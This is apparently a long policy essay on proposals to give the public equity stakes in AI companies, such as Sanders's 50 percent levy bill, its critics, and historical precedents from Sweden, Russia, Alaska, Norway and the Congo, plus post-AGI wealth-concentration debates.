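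President Trump wants companies to give up shares voluntarily. He told reporters that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on economics, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), but his administration has not backed a compulsory levy or a 50 percent stake. In mid-June his cabinet had not settled on a plan. Mueller reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favored putting AI shares into Trump Accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. Trump had ordered officials to plan such a fund in February 2025, but they dropped the broader idea later that year over concerns about the national debt. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about giving up shares, and some Republican senators were skeptical.

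The public may be more enthusiastic. In *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that 69 percent of 1,690 American adults surveyed by the polling company Verasight supported forcing AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public sovereign wealth fund. With a random sample of that size, chance would usually move the result by only about 2 points. Stanciuc warns that the wording of a question can affect the answers, which is a bigger concern here than chance. People who like the idea of a public fund might not want government appointees on company boards, or might change their minds after hearing the arguments against the fund.

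The survey found that a majority supported a large public stake. It came out in July, about a month after news of Altman's and Trump's smaller plans. Critics of co-optation fear that such plans make people less eager for a large stake, but a single survey can't show whether support would have been higher without those plans.

### The disagreement on the left

The socialist magazine Jacobin published much of the left's debate about the plan. Its article *The Criticisms of Bernie's AI Wealth Fund Idea Don't Hold Up* defends the plan and gives Sanders's three reasons for it: AI companies should pay for the human work they trained on, voting shares would let the government steer them, and the public would get dividends or money for the welfare state. An ordinary tax could achieve the first and third. The case for taking voting shares rather than cash therefore depends mostly on whether the government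 would steer the companies well.

Ben Burgis and Dustin Guastella, two other writers in Jacobin, praised the plan and called for nationalizing AI companies. The magazine has also argued that executives who predict enormous job losses from their own products can hardly complain that partial nationalization is unfair.

According to Jacobin's article on democratizing AI, Cecilia Rikap argued that owning a company is different from controlling it, and that an American fund would be a "nationalist trap" because the models also depend on data from the rest of the world. She wants international democratic control and new public institutions. If the fund split its $350 billion among 8 billion people instead of 341 million, each would get about $44 a year, so American voters would have to give up nearly all of their $1,026. Rikap's version would be fairer by her argument, but much harder to pass.

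The same Jacobin article raises a second problem, which would remain even if every country joined. Its writer thinks socialists too often assume that a state-owned AI company would do what the public wants, and calls this close to "pure fantasy". Trump wants government stakes too, and nationalization under his administration could deepen AI's harms. The writer would start by asking whom AI affects and how deeply, and give those people real power over decisions. Workers who could lose their jobs to AI might be the largest group.

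Sanders's bill goes only a little way toward this. It reserves one of the seven seats for labor and requires the commission to consult the secretary of labor. A defender could reply that voters can replace the politicians who choose the commission, but not a founder. But elections are an imprecise way to influence a company, since people vote on many issues at once. Giving power to the people AI affects would also be difficult, because somebody would have to decide how much say a translator who lost her job should have compared with a patient who might live longer because of an AI-designed drug.

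#### Purpose trusts

Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* proposes purpose trusts as an alternative to a large government stake. Unlike an ordinary trust, which holds property for particular people, a purpose trust holds it to serve a stated aim. One trust might own an AI company to make medical research cheaper, and another might own one to help teachers. Profit would come second to each company's aim. According to the article, a large government stake is unlikely to produce good results because very rich people have so much influence over American politics.

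Purpose trusts would spread control among several owners, so one election could not change the direction of every AI company. But each trust would need people to interpret its purpose and someone outside to enforce it. OpenAI's nonprofit had a stated mission and still gave up the profit cap. Unless shareholders donated their shares, the government would also need a levy like Sanders's to acquire them for the trusts, and officials would have to choose the trusts' purposes.

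#### The World Socialist Web Site's critique

The World Socialist Web Site, which belongs to a Trotskyist movement, rejects the plan outright. Its article, published after Sanders's newspaper essay but before the bill, objects that he attacked "oligarchs" and "billionaires" without naming capitalism or calling for expropriation. It argues that the same executives and investors would keep running the companies for profit, with the state as a "junior partner", and workers would decide nothing. The site wants to expropriate the major technology companies, put them under workers' control, and use higher productivity to shorten the working week without cutting pay.

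The bill's findings don't mention capitalism either, and describe AI as a public resource that a few oligarchs have essentially stolen. But leaving out the word doesn't make private ownership look natural. In his essay, Sanders asks who should own and control AI, which treats ownership as a choice. The charge that the public would be a junior partner also fits the bill poorly, since the public would have as many shares and votes as all private owners combined. The critique is right that the companies would still have private shareholders, compete in markets and pay most workers a wage.

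The site's other charge is that the plan provides "the framework for a future bailout". AI companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, and their expected profits may never arrive. If the government owned half of these companies, it would have a strong reason to keep their share prices up. Conservatives share this worry. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that the plan would give the government incentives to make sure the companies never fail.

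The bill bars the fund from spending its own money on bailouts, but Congress could still pay for them with taxes or borrowing. Suppose an AI company needs $50 billion to avoid collapse and would be worth $800 billion if it survived. A government without shares might let it fail, but one that owned half the shares would save a stake worth $400 billion. The rescue would then look like a bargain, even though private shareholders would keep the other $400 billion. A stronger rule could require private owners to give up their shares before any public rescue, which would make a bailout less attractive to them.

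### The case for keeping AI companies private

#### Investment

The American Action Forum argues that the bill would slow innovation, and the bill's matching rule gives good reason to expect this. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and the public fund owns half. The company sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data center, which turns out to be worth exactly what it cost. The company is now worth $110 billion. Under the matching rule, the fund still owns half, or $55 billion, and the new investors own $10 billion. That leaves the earlier private owners with $45 billion, down from $50 billion.

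The investors have lost $5 billion on a $10 billion data center that is worth what it cost. To avoid a loss, they would need it to be worth at least $20 billion. In a round as large as OpenAI's $122 billion in 2026, investors would lose $61 billion if the investment only broke even. Companies could avoid this problem by borrowing or reinvesting profits instead of selling shares, but young companies with large losses can do little of either.

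Another problem is that the $200 million threshold would lead some startups to stay small deliberately. A startup just below it owes nothing but one just above it owes half the company, so owners would come out ahead only if crossing the threshold more than doubled the company's value. O'Keefe and colleagues designed their windfall brackets to avoid sudden jumps like this.

Sanders might accept some of these drawbacks, since he wants the American people to be able to slow AI down. But a levy on new shares would discourage useful projects as much as reckless ones, while the commission could distinguish between them when it votes. Congress could exempt shares that a company sells for cash. In the example, the public's stake would then fall from 50 to about 45 percent, and the commission would lose its guaranteed power to block decisions. Congress could also phase in the levy for growing companies.

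#### Competition

The fund would own half of each of several competing companies. It would gain nothing when OpenAI won a customer from Anthropic, and would lose money if both cut their prices. The American Action Forum notes that American law already bars a person from serving as a director of two competing firms, because a shared director can help them coordinate.

The bill would forbid the commission to use its votes to coordinate rivals, and fair competition is one of its goals. The think tank doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when every public director has the same instructions. If the public directors at all the companies voted to delay dangerous models, for example, it would be hard to tell whether they had coordinated or had each followed the same safety goal. Some people worried about an AI race would welcome a coordinated delay, but the bill makes no exception for one.

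#### Political control

Several critics mainly fear the government's power over the companies. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion", the Miami Herald reported. *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the bill would create an entirely new system of regulation as well as a tax. The American Action Forum expects the government to pick winners and companies to choose suppliers for their ties to the White House rather than for their products.

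Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that the central question is whether the public will have any say as a few companies change work and public discussion. They point out that governments own part of Volkswagen and Renault. They also criticize the Trump administration for acquiring its stakes with little or no public debate. The value of its 10 percent stake in Intel had grown to about five times what the government paid, which shows that a stake can be a good investment but not that officials use it well.

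Sanders's bill has some protections that Trump's deals lack, including fixed terms and published votes. Those protections would be weaker if one party held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. That party could choose people it found acceptable for three of the seven seats and fill the other four with its own members, whose votes would be enough to control the public's half of every large AI company.

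#### Does the public already own part of AI?

Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that Tad DeHaven, of the libertarian Cato Institute, rejects Sanders's comparison with Norway's and Alaska's funds. Those funds invest money from oil that their governments already owned or controlled, while the AI companies belong to private shareholders.

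Sanders answers that AI depends on humanity's collective knowledge, which is also a public resource. This supports some payment to the public, but neither his essay nor the bill explains why the public should get half. The argument also fits some companies better than others. OpenAI trained its models on other people's writing, but Nvidia mostly designs chips, and a company that builds warehouse robots may have collected its own data. The bill would still take half of each. If a court ordered the government to compensate shareholders, the government would owe them about $7 trillion, as much as the fund would be worth.

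### Would the state go easy on companies it owns?

In their Schneier on Security article, Nathan E. Sanders (not the senator) and Bruce Schneier argue that a government dependent on AI companies' profits would have reasons to loosen regulation, tolerate the mistreatment of workers and users, and suppress competition. If Nvidia's value doubled, the fund's stake would double too, so its managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. DeHaven makes a similar point about the government's many roles, since it also buys from, taxes and can prosecute AI companies.

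Their main example is Norway, whose wealth fund owns shares in oil companies. They say this has not made those companies greener, and that the government's dependence on oil has held back its climate policy. They add that American public pension funds put returns ahead of any wider public purpose.

Norway's fund owns only about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, according to the World Socialist Web Site, so it has little power to direct the companies it invests in. The American commission would own half of the AI companies' shares, and its directors could lawfully give up profits for safety. Norway's example may therefore be weak evidence of how the commission would vote. It is better evidence about Congress, which would write the laws on AI while deciding how to spend up to $350 billion a year from the fund. A law that cut AI companies' value by a tenth would reduce that money by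 about $35 billion a year.

To avoid this conflict, Schneier and Nathan Sanders would tax AI companies and separately build an "AI Public Option", models that public institutions develop and run. They mention Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on data centers' energy use and a possible tax on tokens. Private companies would have to match the public model's standards or lose customers. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss model whose training is far more open than that of leading private models. They admit that it doesn't seriously compete with those models on performance.

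Taxes reduce the government's conflict of interest but don't remove it. A government that taxes tokens gets more money when people use more AI, and the corporate income tax already gives it part of every company's profits. But revenue from a tax on energy or tokens doesn't depend on share prices, so the government would have less reason to protect them. The public option would let people choose a different model but give them no control over the private ones. If OpenAI or Anthropic planned a dangerous release, a safer public model would not stop it, but regulators or a commission with half the votes might.

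The two writers also suspect that AI billionaires are open to public stakes because they expect favorable policies worth more than the shares they give up. That could be true of a voluntary 5 percent stake without voting rights. It is less convincing for Sanders's plan, whose 50 percent stake Altman opposed.

### What private owners would keep

Sanders's bill would divide the four main ownership rights between the public and private shareholders:

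| Right | Public | Private shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Half of any dividends, which Congress decides how to spend | The other half |
| Control | Half the votes, and probably about half the board | Half the votes, divided among many owners |
| Sale | The commission may sell the fund's shares, but citizens have nothing to sell | They may still sell their shares to anyone the separation rule allows |
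| Exclusion | No direct right to use the models or data centers | None directly; the company still decides who gets access |

Private ownership would survive a large public shareholding of this kind, but private owners could no longer make decisions alone. Founders who control their companies through special shares would lose the most power. Someone with a few shares in a retirement account would lose half her stake but the least power, because she never had much say. If ownership means setting the agenda for how a thing is used, the public and the private shareholders would become joint owners.

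The right to exclude people would change least. Citizens would own half of OpenAI through the fund, but they would still have to pay for its models, and the company could still turn them away. The commission could push for cheaper or wider access.

The public would keep its half only as long as the arrangement had political support. A later Congress could repeal the levy and sell the shares, much as Sweden closed its wage-earner funds in the early 1990s.

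## What happened when shares and windfalls were spread before?

Sweden's trade unions once planned to acquire most of the country's large companies. The funds that parliament eventually created owned only a few percent of the stock market, and a new government abolished them within eight years. The table compares them with four other attempts to spread shares or windfalls.

| Case | What changed hands | Who controlled it | Could people sell their part? | How it ended |
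|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden's wage-earner funds | Tax money, which the funds spent on shares | Five boards with employee majorities | No | A new government closed them in the early 1990s |
| Russia's vouchers | One voucher per citizen, exchangeable for shares | Mostly company managers | Yes | The program ended in 1994, and a few owners took over the most valuable companies |
| Alaska's Permanent Fund | A yearly payment from invested oil money | State trustees invest; the legislature sets the payment | No | It continues, with smaller payments |
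| Norway's oil fund | The state's oil revenue, invested abroad | The central bank, under government rules | No | It continues to grow |
| Union Minière's offer | Nothing; the company offered 100 million Belgian francs | The colonial government would have spent it | No | The governor refused, and the Congo later nationalized the company |

### Sweden's wage-earner funds

In 1975 Rudolf Meidner, an economist at LO, Sweden's main trade union confederation, proposed that large companies issue new shares worth 20 percent of their profits each year to funds run by the unions. The funds would hold the shares collectively, so no worker could sell any. Meidner wanted to fix a side effect of the unions' own wage policy, under which they demanded the same pay for the same work at every company. The policy helped low-paid workers, but the most profitable companies could have paid more, and their shareholders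 kept the difference.

The plan would have changed ownership fastest at the most profitable companies. If a company's yearly profits are a fraction r of its value, and nobody else receives new shares, then after n years the funds own

1 − 1 / (1 + 0.2r)ⁿ

of it. With profits of 10 percent of its value, the funds would own half the company after about 35 years. With profits of 20 percent, they would need about 18. Altman's levy would take 28 years at any level of profit, and only if citizens sold none of their shares. But a company that made losses would issue nothing under Meidner's plan, however highly investors valued it. OpenAI could have reached its $852 billion valuation without handing over a share.

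LO adopted a version of the plan in 1976. Its allies, the Social Democrats, lost power that year after 44 years in government, and the funds were one of the campaign issues. They returned to power in 1982 and passed a much weaker law, despite a march in Stockholm by about 75,000 opponents. The finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, was supposed to defend the funds, but a photographer caught him writing a rude poem about them during the parliamentary debate.

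Under the 1984 version, five regional funds bought existing shares on the stock market, and companies did not have to issue new ones. A tax on part of companies' profits and a small payroll charge paid for the purchases. Each fund had to stay below 8 percent of the votes in any listed company, so the five together could not reach 40 percent. The funds received no new money after 1990. The center-right government elected in 1991 closed the funds, which by then held about 22 billion kronor, and gave much of the money to research foundations.

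Private ownership in Sweden was about as secure after the funds as before them. Meidner's plan had already lost most of its political support by the time the smaller 1984 measure passed, so that law probably didn't defeat it. One weakness of the funds was that their returns went to the pension system and nobody received a check, so few voters could see that they had lost anything when the new government closed them. Sanders's bill would have the same weakness if Congress spent the money on general services instead of dividends.

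### Russia's vouchers

From October 1992, the Russian government issued a paper voucher to each of the country's nearly 150 million citizens, including children, for a fee of 25 rubles. Each voucher had a face value of 10,000 rubles. People could use it to bid for shares in state companies, hand it to an investment fund, or sell it for cash.

Many people sold their vouchers. Shop prices rose about 26-fold in 1992, and few people could tell which factories would survive. A voucher usually sold for between $5 and $20. Even at $20 each, all the vouchers together were worth only about $3 billion.

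Ownership was unequal from the start because employees got special terms. At most companies, workers and managers chose an option that let them buy 51 percent of the voting shares cheaply. By the time the program ended in mid-1994, insiders held around two thirds of a typical privatized company. Ordinary workers owned much of this stake, but they rarely acted together, and managers often bought them out.

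The largest fortunes mostly came from a separate deal. In 1995 the government borrowed from a few banks and pledged shares in oil and metals companies as security. It never repaid the loans, and the banks sold the shares, largely to their own affiliates, in auctions that kept out most rivals. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's group acquired 78 percent of the oil company Yukos for about $310 million. Within two years the stock market valued Yukos at several billion dollars. The state had kept these shares out of the voucher auctions, so ordinary people's decisions to sell explain only part of the concentration of ownership.

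Of the five cases, Russia's program did the most to establish private ownership, as its designers intended. Anatoly Chubais, who ran it, later described every factory sold as a nail in the coffin of communism. But individual owners could still lose their assets to the state. In 2004 the state auctioned Yukos's main oil-producing unit to collect tax debts, and Rosneft, a state oil company, ended up with it.

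An American who received shares in Nvidia would be much better placed than a Russian with a voucher. Nvidia publishes its accounts, and she could look up the price before selling. Altman's equity fund would also send her new shares every year, so she would not lose everything through one bad decision. But a fair price for a share today may be tiny compared with what it would be worth after a breakthrough. If investors think a company has a 1 percent chance of a breakthrough that makes it 50 times as valuable, and will otherwise keep its value, a share that would be worth $100 without the breakthrough should sell for about $149, ignoring interest and risk. If the breakthrough comes, the buyer has a share worth $5,000 and the seller has spent her $149. A poor person may reasonably take the cash, but the plan then does least for her if the breakthrough comes, which is the case it was meant for.

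### Alaska's dividend

Alaska shares oil income through a state-owned fund, so residents have no shares they could mistakenly sell. The state owns the land under its largest oil fields and leases it to private companies. It received $900 million from a lease sale in 1969 and soon spent most of it. In response, voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral income into a Permanent Fund. The state may spend the fund's earnings but must keep its principal invested. Since 1982, eligible residents have received a yearly dividend, which they lose if they move away.

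For decades, a formula based on the Alaska Permanent Fund's recent earnings set the annual dividend. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend. The legislature has set the amount in budget negotiations since 2017, according to Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024). The dividend was $1,100 in 2017 (Hughes, *PFD amount announced*, 2017) and $1,702 in 2024, including an energy rebate. In 2025 it fell to $1,000, which KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) describes as the smallest in the state's history after adjusting for inflation. The governor had proposed about $3,900.

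The Alaska Permanent Fund still held $83 billion, and the $1,000 dividend was expected to cost $685 million, less than 1 percent of the fund, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). But the fund also pays for 50 to 60 percent of the state's operations. A $3,900 dividend would have cost about $2 billion more, and Alaska's whole education department cost $1.4 billion. When the same fund pays for both schools and dividends, a right to a dividend can become a budget item that competes with other spending.

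Voters seem to have slowed the dividend cuts without stopping them. The Juneau Empire noted that, since 2020, lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years. The dividend for 2026, another election year, was $1,200, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). That included a $200 energy relief payment, without which the amount would have been the same as in 2025.

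#### Did people stop working?

Alaska also offers some of the best evidence on how a permanent payment to everyone affects work. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) compared the state with a "synthetic" Alaska, a mix of other states weighted to match Alaska's employment before the dividend began. For the employment rate, the mix was about 42 percent Utah, 34 percent Wyoming and 9 percent Washington, with smaller shares of other states, according to Equitable Growth's *How does unconditional cash affect the labor market?*.

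The dividend had no effect on employment, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 percent. Jones and Marinescu think some people may have chosen to work less, but residents also spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then needed more staff.

These results provide little evidence about the effects of an income large enough to live on. A family of three received $3,000 in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that some Alaskans spend the dividend on tires or a winter vacation, while others need it for basic costs in places where groceries and gas are very expensive. The explanation also depends on businesses hiring people to meet extra demand. If AI could do the work more cheaply, the same spending would create fewer jobs.

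#### Did the dividend protect the oil companies?

The companies that pump Alaska's oil were private before the dividend and still are. In 2020 Alaskans voted down a measure to raise taxes on the largest oil fields. The vote is weak evidence of the loyalty to companies that critics of public shareholding fear, because the dividend comes from investments around the world and a higher oil tax would hardly have threatened it. The oil companies also spent heavily on the campaign. A fund that held only AI shares would tie people's payments much more closely to AI companies' profits.

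It would also need to be far larger than anything the companies have offered. Alaska's fund holds about $121,000 for each person who receives a dividend, while a 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth $125 for each American.

### Norway's oil fund

Norway saves on an even larger scale but sends no checks to individuals. The state owns the oil under its part of the seabed. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent and owns about two thirds of Equinor, the largest producer. It puts its oil revenue into a fund that the central bank invests abroad. The government aims to spend, on average, no more than the fund's expected return of about 3 percent a year.

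The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is roughly $2.3 trillion, or about $400,000 for each Norwegian. Shares made up about 72 percent of it at the middle of the year, based on figures in Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments*. (Norges Bank Investment Management is the part of the central bank that runs the fund.)

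#### How Norway votes

The fund owns shares in 7,201 companies and can vote at nearly all of them. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Voting is one of our most important means of influence* explains that the fund supports companies by default and leaves most decisions to their boards and managers. In 2025 the fund followed the board's recommendation on 94 percent of resolutions. It backed 73 shareholder proposals on sustainability that year, down from 160 in 2024, according to IPE, a publication for pension investors.

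The fund does oppose managers on some issues, especially executive pay. In November 2026 it again opposed Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, according to Nieuws.nl's *Noors staatsfonds verzet zich tegen megabeloning Musk bij Tesla* (2026). It has also begun to vote on how technology companies work with governments. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the fund would support a proposal at Alphabet, Google's parent, asking for a report on the risk that governments would use Google's cloud and AI for surveillance, censorship or targeting.

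The proposal got 6 percent of the vote, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold 52.7 percent of the votes because their shares carry ten votes each. But the proposal would have failed even without any of the ten-vote shares, with an estimated 18.5 percent support, so most other investors did not want the report either. The founders' votes mattered more for a proposal to give every share one vote, which received 31 percent but would have received about 96 percent without the ten-vote shares.

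The fund held 1.22 percent of the shares in the software company Palantir but only 0.89 percent of the votes, according to ThePrint's *$2.3 trillion Norway fund backs human rights review* (2026). It supported all three shareholder proposals at Palantir in 2026, including one on human rights. The proposals had almost no chance of passing because three co-founders permanently control the board.

Norway's oil was already publicly owned when the state set up the fund to invest the income. If anything, the fund's holdings abroad have made private ownership slightly more comfortable, because they give thousands of companies a large shareholder that rarely objects. The fund's rules limit it to 10 percent of a company's votes, so it could not take over an AI company even if Norwegians wanted it to. A fund like the one OpenAI proposed could easily end up rarely objecting too, unless its founding law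 required it to vote differently.

### How AI differs from oil

Alaska and Norway already owned their oil, as DeHaven pointed out, so a company that wanted it had to accept the state's terms. The company also could not move the oil field elsewhere. The nearest equivalent for AI is the claim that training data belongs to everyone, but AI companies already have the data. Their data centers are hard to move too, but a trained model is a computer file that a company could run in another country unless the law stopped it.

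Oil production is also easier for a state to measure than profits or valuations, which leave more room for dispute. Alaska collects royalties on the oil that companies produce, even in years when they lose money. The token levy that Anthropic mentioned would work most like a royalty, since a company would owe it whenever people used its models. However, a barrel of oil is much the same from year to year, while the price of a token can collapse as computing gets cheaper, so a fixed rate could soon become either negligible or unaffordable.

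Both governments acted early. Alaska created its fund the year before its main pipeline opened, and Norway introduced a special oil tax in 1975, when its production was still small. This supports Huang and Manning's case for sharing wealth before companies become extremely rich. The leading AI companies are already past that stage. Investors bought shares in OpenAI and Anthropic at enormous valuations, and would lose far more from a levy in 2026 than in 2016.

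### Union Minière's offer

The Congolese case is the only one of the five in which a company volunteered to share a windfall. Union Minière, which supplied uranium for the first atomic bombs, feared nationalization when it made its offer in 1946.

The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Proposition de loi réglementant l'exploitation des gisements de minerais uranifères* (1945) was a bill to regulate the mining, possession and transport of uranium ore. It expressed the hope that a United Nations commission would soon control atomic energy.

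The governor refused because the money would draw attention to the company's profits. O'Keefe and colleagues think this reason would matter less today because public companies publish their accounts. This applies to Alphabet and Anthropic, but OpenAI has not yet listed its shares.

The offer is a weak precedent for a windfall clause. Union Minière had already made its fortune, had promised nothing beforehand, and could walk away when the governor refused. It also made the offer to a colonial government that the Congolese had not elected. O'Keefe and colleagues give a closer legal example from American sports. A team owner who wants a city's money for an arena sometimes has to agree by contract to give the public part of the proceeds if the owner later sells the team at a huge profit.

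Governments can also tax windfalls instead of relying on voluntary gifts. A 1951 document published by the US State Department sets out Belgium's case for charging more for the Congo's uranium. Union Minière calculated that buyers were paying $2 to $2.50 more per pound of uranium oxide for ore from Colorado than for ore from the Congo. Belgium argued that the Congo's ore would still be cheaper with an extra surtax of 200 francs per kilogram, then about $1.80 a pound.

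The colonial administration also came to own part of the company. Nkrumah (1965), in *Neocolonialism*, written while he was president of Ghana, put the administration's stake at 18.14 percent, more than three times the 5 percent that OpenAI has reportedly offered the United States. The stake was the largest single block of shares, and it passed to the Congolese government at independence in 1960, but Belgian and British financiers still controlled the company.

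Union Minière kept its mines for another two decades, though the refused offer can hardly have protected it. The Congo took over the mines at the start of 1967. Time put the seized assets at $800 million and reported that the two sides had not yet agreed on compensation.

The takeover changed the mines' ownership more than their management. Under a five-year agreement, a related Belgian company would operate the mines, recruit foreign technicians and market the minerals for about $15 million a year plus expenses. The Congolese government could legally seize the mines, but it did not have enough trained engineers to run them, partly because Belgium had educated very few Congolese beyond secondary school. A government that took over an AI company could face the same problem if the researchers refused to work for it, unless the AI could do their jobs.

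## Would people's claims survive if owners no longer needed workers?

Foreign engineers had some power over the Congo's government because it could not run the mines without them. Workers everywhere have some power of this kind, because employers lose money during strikes, governments need the taxes workers pay, and armies need soldiers who will follow orders. If AI could do all the work that workers and soldiers do, people might lose much of their power to make companies and governments keep a promise to share AI wealth.

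In Restrepo's model, if everyone stopped working, output would fall from A × (Q + H) to A × Q, so a general strike would reduce output by labor's share of income. Once that share has dropped to 1 percent, workers could be paid as well as before and still have almost no leverage from threatening to strike.

### The intelligence curse

In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L, argued that AI would make money more powerful and people less so. Rich people currently have trouble buying talent, because it is scarce and hard to recognize, and the best people often care about something other than money. But anyone with enough computing power could copy an AI that does brilliant research. Money would then buy results directly, and people who started without it would lose their main way to rise. Laine thought everyone might still live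 comfortably on a basic income, but in a society where a person's position depended on what their family owned when AI replaced labor.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) extended the argument to governments. It argues that powerful organizations look after ordinary people both because people produce taxes or profits and because they can threaten an organization's hold on power by voting or rebelling. A government that taxes wages gains from good schools because educated workers earn more, but one that gets its money from a few AI companies gains much less. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether rich countries' budgets start to look more like Saudi Arabia's.

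Drago and Laine named their idea after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. But the curse doesn't affect all resource-rich countries equally. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, each had a single autocrat for decades, and both later earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

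Rulers who don't need their people's work sometimes look after them anyway, but Eibl and Hertog think Oman's rulers built a welfare state in response to credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones. They also point out that a ruler who gives in to a threat can go back on the deal once the threat has passed.

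Norway did better without a revolt, but it was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil. Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary to avoid the curse, but that institutions alone "won't be stable". They also want developers to build AI that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them.

Drago and Laine mostly assume that large owners would keep their property. They expect many companies and states to go on trading, which requires prices and money. They also cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, which found that only war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics have ever greatly reduced inequality. They are much less confident about the claims of people without power. In their view, a basic income or a public dividend could disappear while the biggest fortunes survived, because their owners could still pay for AI and robots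 to protect them.

### Could voters still tax the owners?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to Laine's 2024 essay with *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*, which gives eight reasons to doubt that today's fortunes would last forever. Several are deliberately strange, such as people moving into virtual worlds where wealth doesn't matter. He also mentions that AI might kill everyone or change society so much that property loses its meaning.

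He finds it "pretty likely" that voters would tax the rich. People tolerate large fortunes today partly because capitalism makes the economy grow. They might be less generous to immortal billionaires who did no work. If taxes made fortunes grow more slowly than the economy, everyone would eventually become equal.

This reply assumes that votes will still count when owners no longer need voters' work. Alexander thinks they could, if several AI companies balanced one another or the government controlled enough AI that nobody could overthrow it. He therefore suggests that the US government ask companies to instruct their models to follow the government rather than the company if the two conflict. That would help against a rebellious company, but not against a president who used obedient AI to ignore an election.

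Alexander also shows how much a small, secure claim could be worth. If investments grew a thousandfold in a year and everyone received a basic income of $50,000, someone who saved half of it would have $25 million a year later. But the same growth would leave people born centuries later far behind, because they would start with $50,000 while those alive at the beginning would have had centuries to invest.

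In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, published in January 2026, he called rule by a few rich owners a "tiny shoreline" of possibilities between human extinction and abundance for all. Even then, he wrote, the rich would give some of their wealth away. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged to donate 10 percent of his, which would be a vast amount if he owned several galaxies. People who depended on such gifts would be rich but would have no power to demand them, which is the situation Drago and Laine worry about.

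### Would wealth keep concentrating?

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the Stanford economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ask what would happen if property rights did survive. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns.

"Capital in the 22nd Century" argues that Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past when he claimed that inequality tends to keep growing as the rich accumulate capital. Capital has needed workers to use it, so as the rich accumulated more, each extra piece earned less and workers became more valuable. A third hammer, for example, is of little use to someone with two hands. Robots that could do any job would remove this check, because they wouldn't need workers and would stay useful however many there were.

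If everyone then saved at the same rate, earned the same return and paid the same tax rate, Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich kept saving at higher rates or earning higher returns, inequality would keep rising. Small investors already have trouble buying into fast-growing private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

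Trammell and Patel assume that property rights will last, because they want to know what Piketty's model implies once machines can replace workers. They also assume that governments could still tax capital, and recommend a steep global tax on large fortunes.

A single country would find such a tax hard to enforce. Suppose an investor has $1 billion in each of two countries, and one of them raises its tax. She leaves her existing investments alone but puts all her returns into the other country. At a return of 5 percent, it would take more than eight years for the second country to have twice as much of her capital as the first. At 100 percent, it would have three times as much after one year. Drago and Laine make the related point that a country that taxed its AI companies to pay for a basic income might fall behind countries that didn't.

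Trammell and Patel disagree with Drago and Laine about how people could keep their power. They call it hopeless to try to keep human work necessary forever, since someone would always profit from replacing it. They think people could instead have power through their ability to cause damage, and give the example of a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay her. They think society might find a safe way to turn this power into a say in how laws are written, but they don't explain how.

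### How a public fund could shrink without anyone breaking a promise

Suppose a public fund and private owners each start with half of all capital, and both earn 10 percent a year. The fund pays half of its return to citizens and reinvests the rest, so it grows by 5 percent a year. The owners reinvest everything and grow by 10 percent. After 50 years, the fund holds

1.05⁵⁰ / (1.05⁵⁰ + 1.10⁵⁰) = 11.5 / (11.5 + 117.4) = 8.9 percent

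of all capital. Nobody has stolen from it or broken a law. Citizens are even much better off, because their yearly payment is more than 11 times what it was at the start. But a fund that began with half the votes in every company now has about 9 percent of them.

Different rules give very different results:

| What changes | Fund's part after 50 years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% |
| The fund pays out only a fifth of its return | 29% |
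| The fund reinvests everything | 50% |
| The government taxes private wealth at 2% a year and spends the money | 20% |
| The government taxes private wealth at 2% a year and puts the money into the fund | 43% |
| The same, at 2.5% a year | 50% |

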